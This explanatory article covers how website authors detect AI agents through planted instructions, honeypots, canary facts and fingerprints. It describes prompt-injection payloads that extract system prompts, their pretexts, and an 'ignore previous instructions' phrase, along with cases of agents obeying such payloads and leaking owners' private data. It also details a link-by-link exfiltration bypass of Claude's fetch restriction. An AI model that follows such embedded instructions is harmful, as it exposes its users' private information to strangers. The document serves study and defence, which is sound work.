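GPTBot is also less likely to follow embedded instructions because it crawls pages to collect training data. It has no user's task to carry out and no evident need for a model that can make tool calls.

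GPTBot returned the identifier and Bytespider did not, which counts in Monperrus's favour. If the identifier was in the text surrounding the address, GPTBot must have combined the two. Monperrus describes the payloads only in outline, so it is unclear where the identifier was. But if Bytespider's model could assemble an address from a written description, it should also have been able to fill in the blank with some name. The crawlers may simply have extracted different versions of the address.

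The request with the name "claude" is harder to explain by copying. The client used the name Baiduspider, and Monperrus suggests that Baidu's crawler may run on Claude. One request is weak evidence for that, because any client can use that name and Monperrus reports no check of the IP address in the results. The request might have come from someone else's agent or from a person, and because it lacks the identifier, it cannot be tied to a particular payload.

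### How much a request changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a visitor is an agent after a particular request has arrived. It combines the share of agents among all visitors with the rates at which agents and other visitors make such a request. If all the other visitors are crawlers, the rule is:

```
                                    P(request | agent) × P(agent)
P(agent | request) = ---------------------------------------------------------------
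                     P(request | agent) × P(agent) + P(request | crawler) × P(crawler)
```

Suppose that 5% of a site's visitors are agents and the rest are crawlers, and that 30% of the agents and 10% of the crawlers request the planted address. These numbers are invented, because no one has measured them for a typical site. Out of 1,000 visitors, 15 of the 50 agents and 95 of the 950 crawlers would request the address. A request therefore raises the probability that the visitor is an agent from 5% to 15 in 110, or about 14%, but the visitor is still more likely to be a crawler.

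Now suppose 20% of agents fill the blank correctly, but only 0.05% of crawlers do. Out of 1,000 visitors, 10 agents and, on average, about half a crawler would fill it correctly. The probability that a correctly filled blank came from an agent is about 95%, even though fewer agents fill the blank than request the bare address.

The difference arises because agents are three times as likely as crawlers to make a bare request, but 400 times as likely to fill the blank. The second ratio is only as reliable as the estimate for crawlers. If 1% of crawlers filled the blank, perhaps because they tried common words in every empty parameter, the probability would drop to about 51%. An author can reduce this risk by asking for something hard to guess, such as an answer that depends on the content of the page.

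The starting share of agents among visitors matters just as much. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, counted only 8 potential AI agents among 8,130,731 hacking attempts on a decoy server. If one visitor in a million is an agent, the same correctly filled blank would mean only a 0.04% chance that the visitor was an agent. When agents are that rare, an author needs several kinds of evidence, or a blank that almost no ordinary program could fill.

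Ten bare requests from one crawler are little more evidence than a single request, because a crawler that tries one planted address will probably try all of them. A second test is more informative if crawlers that passed the first by chance are still likely to fail it.

### Requests without an agent

Link previews are a common cause of misleading callbacks. When someone pastes an address into a chat, the chat service often fetches the page to show its title and a picture. *A page that hides a sentence for AI* (mwheelz, 2026) lets visitors create a short-lived link, paste it into any chat, and see which crawler opened it before any person clicked on it. If an agent repeated a callback address in its answer, the chat service could fetch that address for a preview even though the agent had never requested it.

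Security scanners open links to check them for malware, and vulnerability scanners try large numbers of addresses. In Monperrus's experiment, about 20 of the 48 external requests came in a burst of scanning on a single day. Those requests carried no identifier, so he could easily separate them from the rest. A scanner that copied complete addresses from the page source would have been harder to exclude.

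People can also trigger a callback. A visitor may read the source code and open the address, or someone may post it on a forum. If a forum post embeds the address as an image, every reader's browser will request it. Modern browsers usually send a header that marks the request as one for an image, so the server can discard these requests.

An address that expires after a few minutes reduces several of these problems because people and previews have less time to reach it. But it fails to record any agent that returns to the link later in a long task.

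### Agents without a request

An agent can read a page without triggering a callback. The fetch tool may have removed the hidden text, or a smaller model may have left it out of its summary of the page. The agent may not have permission to make another request, or it may see the instruction and ignore it. In Search Engine World's test, three of the twelve assistants warned the user about the hidden instruction, so they had read it.

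Some safeguards block the best evidence, a request for an address in which the agent has filled in a blank. The address restriction in Anthropic's fetch tool would let an agent request a planted address exactly as the page printed it, but the tool should refuse the new address created by filling in a blank. An agent with command-line access could still send that request with a program such as curl.

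Caching can also leave a reading unrecorded, because a model can receive a stored copy of the page without any request to the site. The copy may come from a search engine whose crawler visited weeks earlier. The server's log then contains the crawler's visit but no request from the time of the user's question.

In the invented example, 80% of agents leave the blank unfilled, so the probability that a visitor who leaves it unfilled is an agent falls only from 5% to about 4%. An empty log usually gives an author little basis for concluding that no agent read the page.

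### Invisible links in AI Labyrinth

*Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced a trap for crawlers in which Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, uses bare requests. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is collecting pages without permission, it adds invisible links to the page. These lead to AI-generated pages that link to more AI-generated pages. Their text covers real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation, but is unrelated to the site. Cloudflare generates the pages in advance and marks them so that search engines don't index them.

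Cloudflare designed the maze to waste the crawler's time and identify it. Cloudflare reasons that people never see the links and that no human would go four links deep into irrelevant text, so it is highly confident that a visitor who follows them is a bot. It uses the record to train its detection systems for all customers.

A visit also shows that the crawler ignored the site's instructions. According to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation, the links carry a nofollow tag, which marks them as links crawlers should not follow. Cloudflare logs one event when it inserts the links and another when a crawler follows one, so site owners can compare the two counts. Monperrus's results give only the requests that arrived.

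This evidence is enough for Cloudflare's purpose, because a site owner who wants to stop unauthorised copying does not care whether a language model chose the link. It would be poor evidence that the visitor was an agent, because a program that opens every link will enter the maze, and an agent with a specific question has little reason to open a page on an unrelated subject.

The high confidence also depends partly on who receives the links. Cloudflare shows them only to visitors it already suspects, so most visitors who could follow them are bots. Cloudflare also acknowledges that bots now look for hidden links to avoid them, and it plans to respond by building networks of more realistic pages.

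### A hidden registration notice in Drosera

Drosera, an open-source honeypot released in 2026, tries to distinguish agents from crawlers by giving them an instruction to understand. Each page contains a hidden notice that asks automated clients to register before they index, summarise or act on the site's content. To register, a client requests a ticketed address on the same site. The notice also asks the client to add a header describing its task in one sentence.

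Each session gets a different ticket, which the server signs with a secret key. A visitor cannot forge a valid ticket, so one that comes back must have come from a page or file that Drosera served. To reach different kinds of agent, Drosera places its bait in an HTML comment, a hidden block and a visible footer line that points to the site's llms.txt file. The robots.txt and llms.txt files also contain their own tickets.

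Drosera keeps three separate scores, which estimate whether a visitor is automated, whether a language model controls it, and whether it means harm. Fast requests at regular intervals raise only the automation score. The program classifies a visitor as an agent only if the visitor shows a sign of having understood the notice or sends a user-agent header that names an AI product.

Drosera keeps request speed and missing image downloads out of its language-model score. Counting them would make many ordinary scripts look like agents, because weak signals can add up quickly. Within a score, Drosera combines signals with a formula called noisy-OR, which multiplies together the chances that each signal is misleading and subtracts the result from one. Ten signals with a hypothetical strength of 0.2 each would give a combined score of 0.89.

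A returned ticket does not by itself prove that a visitor followed the notice. The notice prints the whole path, including the ticket, so a program that searches text for addresses could copy the path. In the Vercel and MERJ experiment, Googlebot completed partial addresses by adding the name of the current site. Drosera's developers call compliance with the notice "a proof, not a heuristic", arguing that a crawler reads only proper links and doesn't recognize instructions. Drosera assigns its highest confidence class, "confirmed", to any visitor that returns a ticket.

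The header is stronger evidence because a program that copies addresses would not create a new header and write a relevant sentence in it. But an agent whose fetch tool accepts only an address cannot add the header, so Drosera will sometimes have to rely on the ticket. The ticket would be better evidence if it had to be assembled from parts, which an agent that understood the notice could do. The Vercel and MERJ experiment also found that Googlebot did not join an address that the page gave in separate parts.

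In Drosera's published demonstration, a crawler scores 0 for language-model control and an agent that follows the notice scores 100. The visitors are synthetic, so the demonstration shows that the scoring works as designed but is little evidence of its accuracy on a public site. The developers also note that an agent that ignores the notice looks like any other script, and that a person who browses with scripts turned off looks automated. They add that logs from before the bait was installed cannot be used to identify an agent by its response to the bait.

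Drosera can delay a visitor in a maze of meaningless text, but its rules prohibit attacks on the agent. A check rejects any bait designed to override an agent's instructions, obtain its system prompt or passwords, make it run code or send it to another site. The developers say they prohibit these attacks because the agent's owner usually does not know what it is doing. Drosera's notice is therefore a narrower test than those in honeypots that request a system prompt.

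### Different facts for each visitor

Callbacks and registration notices both depend on a new request. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead gave every visitor slightly different facts and looked for those facts in chatbots' answers. If one crawler receives a page that places a fictional person in New York and another receives a version that places her in Los Angeles, the city in a chatbot's answer shows which crawler supplied its copy.

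The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten facts that varied by visitor. They treated requests with the same user-agent header and network operator as coming from one visitor, and gave that visitor the same facts every time. Each site received an average of 592 distinct visitors. After two months, in March and April 2026, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites.

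Each conversation had two prompts. The first told the chatbot to search the web and answer questions about the varying facts. The second asked whether it had found other versions of the site, in case it could also access copies that other crawlers had collected.

A matching fact can be a coincidence. A chatbot may invent a town that happens to be on the list, or find a real person with a similar name. The researchers therefore linked a chatbot to a crawler only when its answers included at least two facts unique to that crawler. They estimated the chance of an accidental match at about one in a thousand for one fact and one in a million for two.

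Those odds apply to one particular crawler. The least varied fact had 4,761 possible values, and hundreds of visitors had each received one. If all values were equally likely, an invented value would match at least one visitor's about one time in eight. Two invented values would both match the same visitor on the same site only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the two-fact rule prevents most chance matches. The researchers also discarded numbers, which chatbots often round, and names that formed part of longer names.

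The researchers traced answers from 18 of the 22 chatbots to crawlers. The other four returned nothing about the sites. Many of the matches agreed with the companies' disclosures. ChatGPT, for example, repeated facts that only OpenAI's search crawler had received. Other routes were less visible. Perplexity repeated facts served only to Google's crawler, and Kimi repeated facts served to clients with many different browser names.

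To rule out imitation of Google's crawler, the researchers checked which network the visits came from. Every visit that supplied a matching fact came from Google's own network, so the chatbots more likely obtained the text through search results than by visiting the sites under Google's name.

The researchers then took half of the sites offline and used a robots.txt file to ask all crawlers to stay away from the others. Of the 18 chatbots, 12 kept returning the sites' content under both conditions. Only Duck.ai stopped under both. An offline site cannot log a callback, so checking the chatbots' answers detected readings that a callback address would have missed.

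The method shows which crawler supplied the text, but not whether a model would have followed an instruction in it. It works only if the author asks the chatbot the right question and the answer includes the facts. The author would not see a private conversation between a user and an agent. The sites were few and new, and all the queries came from one university network, so chatbots may use other crawlers for other sites or regions.

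### Identifying the caller

The author can examine a callback request, which may reveal the program that sent it. Borysenko tested each coding agent and chat assistant three times, and each one sent the same headers and the same number of requests every time. The table lists what distinguished the coding agents. A HEAD request asks the server for information about a page without its content.

| Coding agent | Name in the user-agent header | Requests per prompt | Behaviour |
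|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Chrome, followed by Aider | 1 | Runs a full browser |
| Antigravity | Go-http-client | 2 | HEAD request, then the page |
| Claude Code | axios | 1 | Fetches the page directly |
| Cline | curl | 4 | Also looks for files that describe an API |
| Cursor | got | 2 | HEAD request, then the page |
| GitHub Copilot | Visual Studio Code and Chrome | 1 | Sends browser headers but does not fully render the page |
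| Junie | curl | 3 | Fetches several pages in sequence |
| OpenCode | Chrome | 1 | Runs a full browser |
| Windsurf | colly | 1 | Fetches the page directly |

These patterns can separate agents that give the same name. Cline and Junie both sent "curl/8.4.0", but Cline searched for API descriptions while Junie moved through the pages. Antigravity and Cursor both began with a HEAD request but gave different names.

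Borysenko measured how often each agent produces a pattern, but not how often other software produces the same one. Many ordinary scripts use curl and axios, so a request with either name is weak evidence of an agent. All the measurements also come from one test site, and the patterns are specific to particular versions.

More detailed fingerprints combine several layers of a connection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that operate a browser, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study's server recorded the timing of requests, the HTTP headers and the TLS handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection. During the handshake, a client lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list depends on its software. If a client identifies itself as Chrome but its list does not match Chrome's, the name is probably false.

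The researchers also built pages to test how agents read. In one task, a button appeared only when the mouse moved over a panel, so an agent that found it without moving the mouse had probably read the source code. In a quiz, the visible answers did not match the labels in the HTML. A script recorded mouse movements, typing and scrolling, and sent its data only when the visitor left the page or its memory filled up, so that its requests would not distort the traffic.

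Some agents made detectable mistakes in their headers. AutoGen gave inconsistent user-agent information, and Browser Use sent a combination of headers that a normal browser would not. The agents from Anthropic and Google configured their connections in nearly the same way but differed in how they moved the mouse and pressed keys.

A simple classifier using all the features distinguished the six agents, people and conventional crawlers with 100% accuracy. It was much less reliable after only three requests, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and false identifications) of just over 60%. The classifier only had to choose among the kinds of visitor in the study, whereas a public site also receives unfamiliar software. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that different applications can share the same TLS fingerprint.

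A callback often provides only one or two requests and no mouse movements, so its sender is harder to identify than an agent that spends several minutes on a site. The agent may also use different programs for different steps. For example, a coding agent could read the page with its fetch tool and then request the planted address with curl, which would leave two different fingerprints for a single reading. A token made for that visit would still connect the two requests.

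## Payloads that ask an agent for its system prompt

A callback can show that something read a page, but it usually reveals little about who runs the agent or what task it has. The system prompt often contains both, so some authors write payloads that request it. Known examples come from security researchers' honeypots, a code repository that offers agents fake rewards, and a sign-up form on a small social network.

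### What a system prompt contains

A coding agent's system prompt specifies which product the model belongs to, how it should behave and which tools it can use. In *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye obtained three such prompts by routing the network traffic of seven coding agents through a program that decrypted their requests to AI providers. He did this between July and September 2025. Claude Code sent the largest requests, mostly 200 to 300 KB, and each contained the session's history and a long list of tools and their uses. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also included the project's path and file structure in its requests.

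Some of this material is not part of the system prompt, but an agent asked for everything before the user's first message may copy it too. People who run agents also add their own instructions, so two copies of the same product can have different prompts.

A page's author might want the prompt to confirm that the visitor is a model. An ordinary crawler has no system prompt, so returning a plausible one is much better evidence than requesting a URL planted in the page. The prompt can also reveal the agent's purpose. Reworr and Volkov tried to extract prompts from visitors to their decoy server to learn the goals of attacking agents.

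An attacker can also use the system prompt to find weaknesses. If it lists the agent's tools, the attacker knows which tool to name in the next payload. In their GitHub study, Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks in issues and pull requests, the pages where people report problems and propose changes to a project's code. Nine of the attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields. Those attackers did not need to extract anything, because the projects publish the workflow files that contain the names. Attackers who target a private agent have no such file to read, so its system prompt is more useful to them.

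None of the 43 attacks was meant mainly to extract the system prompt. Nineteen were meant to steal passwords, access tokens and similar secrets, 16 to make the agent do a side job, and eight to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request. The study left out visible text and honeypots that researchers had set up to observe agents, so it would have missed several of the known requests for system prompts.

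### How the payloads work

An extraction payload usually begins with a pretext that makes handing over the system prompt seem like part of the agent's task. The author may present the request as registration, verification or a rule for contributors. In one attack on Google's gemini-cli repository, hidden text described a fake maintenance mode in which the agent had to run a command to verify the system. Another account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories and required any agent that took it on to follow the account and star all its repositories before fixing the problem. Neither attacker was after a system prompt, but the same pretexts would work equally well for requesting one.

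Contribution rules are an especially convincing pretext because real projects have them. For example, the fleetdm/fleet repository contains a hidden instruction for agents to add the names of their tool and model to any pull request they write. Nakibly and Babo examined one pull request in which the agent had complied. About 32% of the 313 defensive texts they found in newly created issues and pull requests contained similar requests. A request for the whole system prompt extends this practice to much more sensitive information, and an agent has to recognise the difference.

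The payload's author may also imitate text that the agent trusts. Several of the hidden attacks on GitHub began with a label in capitals that presented them as system messages or updates to the agent's instructions. Others copied the style of a note from the project's own software. Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a text partly by its style, which helps to explain why an author would do this.

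A payload may ask for the system prompt without using that term. Its author can call the text a startup configuration or describe it as everything the model received before the user's first message. Unusual names may help the request get past filters and training that target familiar wording, although no one has measured how much difference they make. The payload may also demand an exact copy, since a summary would leave out details and be harder to check.

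Finally, the answer needs a route back to the author.

| Route | Who receives the answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter in a callback address | The owner of the address | Long text may not fit |
| Form on a website | The site's operator | The agent must be able to submit the form |
| Text of a pull request | Anyone who can see the repository | The agent needs an account that can contribute |
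| Visible reply | Whoever is in conversation with the agent | The page's author is usually not in the conversation |

A system prompt can run to thousands of words, so it fits more easily in a pull request than in a web address. Getting the agent to include the prompt in a visible reply is useful mainly in direct injection, where the attacker reads the reply. A decoy server is an exception, because it receives every command the agent types and can respond with another request.

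### Palisade Research's decoy server

Reworr and Volkov built their LLM Agent Honeypot at Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. The honeypot imitated a weakly protected computer that accepted connections over SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands. They modified Cowrie, an existing honeypot program, to place injections in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files on the server. To attract attackers, they gave the servers names that looked sensitive and listed them on Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected devices. The servers used ten IP addresses in various countries.

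Before the public trial, the researchers tested their injections on hacking agents that ran on GPT-4o. The well-known command to ignore previous instructions worked in 82% of attempts against one agent design but only 6% against another. A message presented as important information for completing the task worked in 100% of attempts against both. When they used the same kind of message to request the system prompt, the success rate fell to 40%. They therefore designed the honeypot to request a harmless action first and to ask for the prompt only if the visitor complied.

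An agent should be able to answer a question written in ordinary language, while a conventional attack script should not. Palisade Research gives the example of command output that describes the password as the name of the first US president. A person could answer too, so the researchers also measured response times. GPT-4o agents averaged 1.2 seconds in the tests. A fast response makes a human visitor less likely, but timing alone cannot separate agents from scripts, since the bots that attacked the public servers averaged 0.67 seconds.

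The public trial found eight potential agents among millions of attempts over about three months. Only one passed both tests, according to Palisade Research, and even that case is uncertain. One of the 37 measured responses in its session was to an injection. The median response time was 1.72 seconds, slightly above the 1.7 seconds within which the test agents typically replied. The researchers asked the potential agent for its system prompt but did not get it.

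The responses in another session complied with the injections, but the median response time was over four seconds and some gaps were longer than ten. Reworr and Volkov thought a person had probably read the messages and followed their instructions.

The failed extraction is only weak evidence that the fast visitor was not an agent, because extraction also failed in 60% of the tests with known agents. If the researchers had been 80% sure that the visitor was an agent, and if a visitor that wasn't an agent could never have produced a prompt, the failure would have lowered their confidence only to about 71%.

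Reworr and Volkov published these figures in January 2025, when GPT-4o was still a current model. The number of attacking agents and how models respond to such requests may have changed considerably since then.

### Beelzebub's decoy website

Mario Candela later applied a similar method to a website, using the open-source honeypot framework Beelzebub. According to a summary on daily.dev, which collects articles for software developers, his pages contained two layers of bait: fake credentials in HTML comments, and injections intended for any language model that read the page.

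Within hours, the honeypot recorded 58 requests over 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by relaying their traffic. The client names in the requests switched between curl, Python and a browser. The visitor extracted the fake credentials, sent requests in bursts and changed its approach during the session. Candela attributed this behaviour to an autonomous agent.

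That explanation is plausible but not certain. A script can search comments for anything that looks like a password, and a person testing websites for weaknesses may switch between the same three kinds of client. Many people can use a Tor exit node at once, so the requests may have come from more than one visitor. The change of approach is harder to explain with a simple script, but a person could have made it.

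The summary does not report a reply to any of the injections, which would have been stronger evidence, or an extracted system prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a suspected agent behaves than about prompt extraction. Candela proposes combining the methods: bait that a visitor must understand, an analysis of the visitor's behaviour, and an injection that requests a response.

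### OpenAgents and the fake bounties

The clearest cases of agents revealing their prompts come from OpenAgents, a GitHub repository that advertises payments for fixing problems in its code. Some people run agents that look for such bounties and submit fixes, hoping to earn money. Anand's *bounty hunting agent ecosystem 2* lists five of the repository's offers, worth between $2,200 and $9,000.

Most of the issues add a requirement for contributors. One requires a block at the top of the contributed code with the full text the agent received before any user interaction, its operating system, and the paths of its home and working directories. In another, the stated reason is that the project's automated checks need the text to trace each contribution. Anand identifies at least nine more issues with variants of the same request.

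OpenAgents states these requirements openly in its issues, but it hides text in its contribution guide. A visible notice in the guide says that the project is academic research, the bounties are symbolic and nobody will merge the contributions. HTML comments, visible only in the raw file, describe this notice as irrelevant metadata and tell automated systems to ignore it.

Anand gives several examples of what agents submitted in June 2026:

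- One contribution contained the opening of a prompt for the coding agent OpenCode, with the name of the machine's home directory.
- Another began with the line that identifies Claude Code to its model. It also listed the version of Windows, the Linux system running inside it, several installed programs and the address of a network proxy.
- A contribution from an agent in the Trae code editor described its role as a "GitHub money-making digital employee" that looked for bounties in multiple repositories.

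The Trae text reads like a summary, but it reveals more about the agent's purpose than the standard opening lines of OpenCode and Claude Code. Those lines mostly confirm which product the agent used. Anand shows only parts of the contributions, so it is unclear from his examples how many agents pasted a complete prompt.

One contributor asked the repository's maintainers to delete two pull requests because they contained prompts, a home directory path and apparently a wallet address. The contributor had already closed both and deleted the fork they came from, but worried that the text might still be visible. Sending private text through a pull request makes it public, and the agent's owner may be unable to remove it.

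On 21 May, another person opened an issue warning agents about the symbolic bounties. The repository's automated account immediately closed and locked it, with a message that only existing contributors and members could open issues. The same account closed agents' pull requests for not fully solving the problem and invited the agents to submit a new version within two hours. Each resubmission gave OpenAgents another chance to collect the agent's prompt.

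The repository seems to have received a lot of traffic. Its issues and pull requests, which GitHub numbers in a single sequence, rose from 2,234 on 21 May to 5,502 around 25 June. They include spam and reports from automated scanners, and Anand does not count how many contributions contained private information.

Some agents, or the people who ran them, appear to have become more careful. The account that had pasted the Claude Code text later submitted only its name, model, software version and operating system. Another account closed two pull requests to Lux, another bounty project, after noting that it had merged nothing since May 2025. Anand sees this as a sign that agents are learning, although their owners could also have changed the agents' instructions.

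OpenAgents shows that agents will reveal such information when doing so looks necessary to complete their task. It does not show how often a random web page could obtain it, because these agents had an incentive to satisfy the repository's rules and already had a way to publish text there. The operators also published information about the agents' owners, who may not have known what their agents were doing. Drosera's rules forbid this kind of bait partly for that reason.

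### Sign-up forms on Lemmy

Lemmy is a discussion platform made up of separately run servers called instances. Many instances require new users to answer a question before joining, and a few have added instructions for language models to their sign-up forms. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, posted by the security expert Bruce Schneier on 2 September 2026, includes an email that describes a survey of these forms.

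In an email, the sender claimed to have contacted 497 instances and received responses from 477. Of these, 257 required an application, and eight of the 257 contained an instruction not meant for people. Only one, on a single-user instance, was an attempt to extract the applicant's system prompt. The sender did not say whether any applicant complied.

The other seven forms tried to make a model identify itself or fail the application. The largest instance, lemmy.ml, told bots to ignore the earlier questions and answer a simple sum. Another form used invisible Unicode characters to tell applicants to include a particular word among their interests. The answers to these requests reveal less than a system prompt would, but they are easier to check. A site administrator can look for the answer to a sum, whereas a supposed system prompt needs further investigation.

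Schneier did not say he had checked the survey, and its figures remain unverified. The sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. When a reader suggested that the sender might be a person pretending to be an AI, Schneier replied that this was possible but that both emails he had published sounded like AI.

Eight of 257 is 3.1%, as the email states, and lemmy.ml's 58,455 users account for most of the 67,110 that the sender attributes to the eight instances. The sender counts 59 invisible characters in one form but decodes a message of only 56 characters from them, a difference that formatting characters could explain. The sender read the questions through an interface that requires no login, so someone else could repeat the survey, but the forms may have changed since then.

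Even if the figures are correct, the forms are a poor guide to the wider web. Administrators wrote them to keep automated applicants out, and an agent encounters them only when it tries to join. Agents that read documentation may never submit a form.

### Is the extracted prompt real?

A language model can produce a convincing system prompt without copying the one it received. Public collections contain many system prompts, and most have a similar structure. The model could combine its knowledge of that structure with details from the page and invent the rest, as one agent invented an SSH key for Thinkst's decoy.

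Repeated extraction can help show whether an agent copied its system prompt or made one up. The author requests the text in several sessions, preferably wording the request differently each time, and compares the results. If the prompt is genuine, long passages should match word for word, while details such as the date or working directory should change between sessions. Invented text is more likely to vary in the order of the rules, the names of tools and small points of wording.

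Matching answers from separate sessions don't prove that a model has output its real system prompt, because it may be repeating a prompt it memorised during training or inventing the same answer each time. Answers may also differ without being invented, since the product may have changed between sessions or the model may have shortened the text.

One account submitted two descriptions of its system to OpenAgents, and it is unclear whether both are accurate. Both named Claude Code and the same model, Opus 4.8. The first described Linux running inside Windows, with Node version 20.11.0, while the second listed Windows and Node version 24.15.0. The agent may have invented some of these details. But Windows and the Linux system inside it can have separate versions of Node, so both descriptions could be accurate.

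Comparing a leaked prompt with a copy obtained by another method gives better evidence of whether it is genuine. Pye read prompts in network traffic as the agents sent them, so his copies did not depend on whether a model would repeat them, or how accurately. They are a useful reference for the versions he tested. He studied Claude Code 1.0.85, for example, so a prompt from a much later version could differ considerably from his copy and still be genuine.

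Public collections are easier to use but less reliable. sahiixx's *Contributing to AI Coding Tools Repository* accepts both official prompts and reverse-engineered ones. If an extracted text repeats a mistake from a collected prompt, the model may have learned it from the collection. A match is more convincing if the extracted text also contains correct details that no published copy includes.

The author can also compare the text with the agent's behaviour. If the prompt names a tool, the agent may use that tool later in the session. If it names a particular product, the headers and sequence of requests should match that product. In a public honeypot, the author usually cannot check with the agent's owner.

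The system prompt a payload extracts may be real but belong to a different model than the payload's author expects. Pye found that Claude Code, whose main model in his tests was Claude Sonnet 4, also used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for tasks such as identifying the files a command had read. The smaller model received its own short instructions. Junie also used a small model to summarise the agent's steps. If a small model reads a fetched page and follows the payload, it can reveal only the text it received, which may not include the main agent's prompt or the developer's conversation.

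An operator could also prepare a decoy, a false prompt for the agent to give anyone who asks. A well-written decoy would stay the same over repeated extractions, might name believable tools, and would be hard to detect unless the agent's later behaviour contradicted it. An extracted prompt is therefore usually better evidence that a language model answered than of the agent's owner, purpose or complete instructions.

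### Does a leaked system prompt do harm?

Security specialists disagree about whether operators should try to keep system prompts secret. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put system prompt leakage seventh in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk as the exposure of internal instructions and policies, and relates it to an established category of software weakness, the exposure of sensitive information.

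The programmer Simon Willison recommends not trying to prevent leaks, because he considers them inevitable and thinks that attempting secrecy only makes them more embarrassing. In *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, Willison (2023) discussed how Marvin von Hagen got GitHub Copilot Chat to display its instructions by claiming to be an OpenAI developer. Those instructions included a rule against revealing them.

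Later evidence partly supports his view. The Decoder reports that the developer Lucas Valbuena tested the agent platform OpenClaw with the security tool ZeroLeaks. With Gemini 3 Pro, the tool reported an 84% extraction rate and obtained the full system prompt on its first attempt. The platform scored 2 out of 100 for security with that model, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. These scores apply to one platform and one testing tool, but they suggest that the choice of model can make extraction harder, though not hard enough to treat a prompt as secret.

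Keeping a system prompt secret is even harder when the agent runs on its user's computer. Pye controlled the machine and could read its traffic, so he obtained prompts without persuading any model to reveal them. A company cannot expect an instruction in the prompt to stop a user from doing the same.

The security company Casco argues that indifference to leaks is dangerous. The first case in its *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents* begins with a leaked system prompt and ends with access to customers' data. Casco reports that the agents' tools did not properly check who was allowed to use them. Casco sells security services and has an interest in emphasising the danger, but the case shows how a leaked prompt can tell an attacker which tools exist, and how a missing permission check can then let the attacker use them.

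Much of the disagreement depends on what the operator puts in the prompt and what protects the tools. If a prompt contains a password, anyone who extracts the prompt can use the password. If a tool's only protection is an instruction not to misuse it, someone who knows about the tool can try to get around the instruction. An operator can avoid both problems by storing passwords elsewhere and checking permissions in the software that runs the tool. A leak would then do much less damage, though competitors might copy the instructions and attackers might learn which wording to avoid.

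Willison's advice concerns the product's own instructions, but the OpenAgents contributions also contained information about the people who ran the agents, including their home directories, network settings and plans for earning money. Publishing the product's instructions in advance would not have protected these details, because they were not part of a standard prompt. An operator can accept that its own instructions will leak and still try to stop the agent from sending users' information to strangers.

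## How private data leaves in the address of a request

An agent can send a user's private information to a stranger even if its only tool reads web pages. To fetch a page, the agent sends the server an address. If the agent writes private information into that address, the server's owner receives it.

### What a read-only request sends

Fetch tools usually request a page with GET, which normally has no message body. The server still receives the path after the domain name and any parameters after the question mark. Encryption hides both from other people on the network, but the server decrypts them to find the page. It logs them even if it replies with an error.

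These two invented log entries look much alike:

```
GET /reader-check?id=k7f29q
GET /reader-check?id=k7f29q&employer=northgate-dental
```

The first is a fixed callback. The page's author wrote the whole address, so the request shows only that something read the page. In the second, the agent filled in part of the address with the name of its user's employer. The agent may treat both requests as reading a page, but the second also reveals where the user works.

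A provider's privacy terms don't bind the websites its AI agent visits. Anthropic offers developers an arrangement under which it does not retain their data, but it warns that publishers may keep any parameters in the addresses Claude fetches.

Willison's collection *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a simple example from October 2025. The security team at Brave, which makes a web browser, tested Fellou, a browser with a built-in agent. They asked the agent to open a page containing instructions to look up the title of the user's latest email in Gmail and then open an address ending with that title. The agent went to Gmail and sent the title out, using only its ability to open pages.

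### The Claude web_fetch case

Anthropic tried to prevent this by letting its web_fetch tool open only addresses already in the conversation. When the company released the tool for developers in September 2025, Willison tested the version in the consumer Claude app. It refused addresses that Claude had built itself, so he concluded that nobody could use the tool to extract data.

In July 2026, the security researcher Ayush Paul described a way around the rule in *The Memory Heist*. He chose the consumer assistant because it adds a summary of recent conversations to every new one and can search the full history when asked. A new conversation can therefore contain private information before the user types anything.

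Paul first asked Claude to visit an address on his server that ended with his name. The tool refused because it accepted an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page the tool had already fetched linked to it. Accepting linked addresses lets an assistant browse a site, but the site's owner chooses the links.

Paul therefore built a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page that his server generated on request, with another set of links that added one more letter to the address. The later pages also had a link that added a hyphen, to separate words. When he asked Claude to spell out his name, the server logged ten requests, and the last address contained his full name. Claude revealed the name through the links it chose, without composing any of the addresses itself.

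Paul asked for the spelling himself in that test, but an attacker would have to put the request in the page. Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude treated a fake loyalty scheme as suspicious. Paul had more success with a coffee shop's website behind an imitation of Cloudflare's bot check. According to the page, AI assistants could now enter if they identified their user, but the fetch tool's limits meant they had to pick out the name letter by letter.

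The server showed the false check only to clients with Claude-User in their user-agent header, so a person who opened the same link saw an ordinary website. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), once Claude had accepted the check, the page could request other information about the user. Paul obtained his own name, employer and home town, and nothing in the conversation made this obvious. He was testing his own account, so the result doesn't show how often the method would have worked on other people.

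Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, calls the case an example of the "lethal trifecta", his name for a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The address rule was meant to remove the third element. It blocked the usual attack, in which the model appends data to an address, but it did not cover data that the model could convey through its choice of link.

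Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid him no bounty. It then stopped web_fetch from opening links found in pages the tool had fetched, according to Willison. By 16 July, *« Les gens leur confient tout »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) had also reported a fix. The change blocks Paul's method, but it also means Claude can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless the user supplies the chapter's address or a search returns it.

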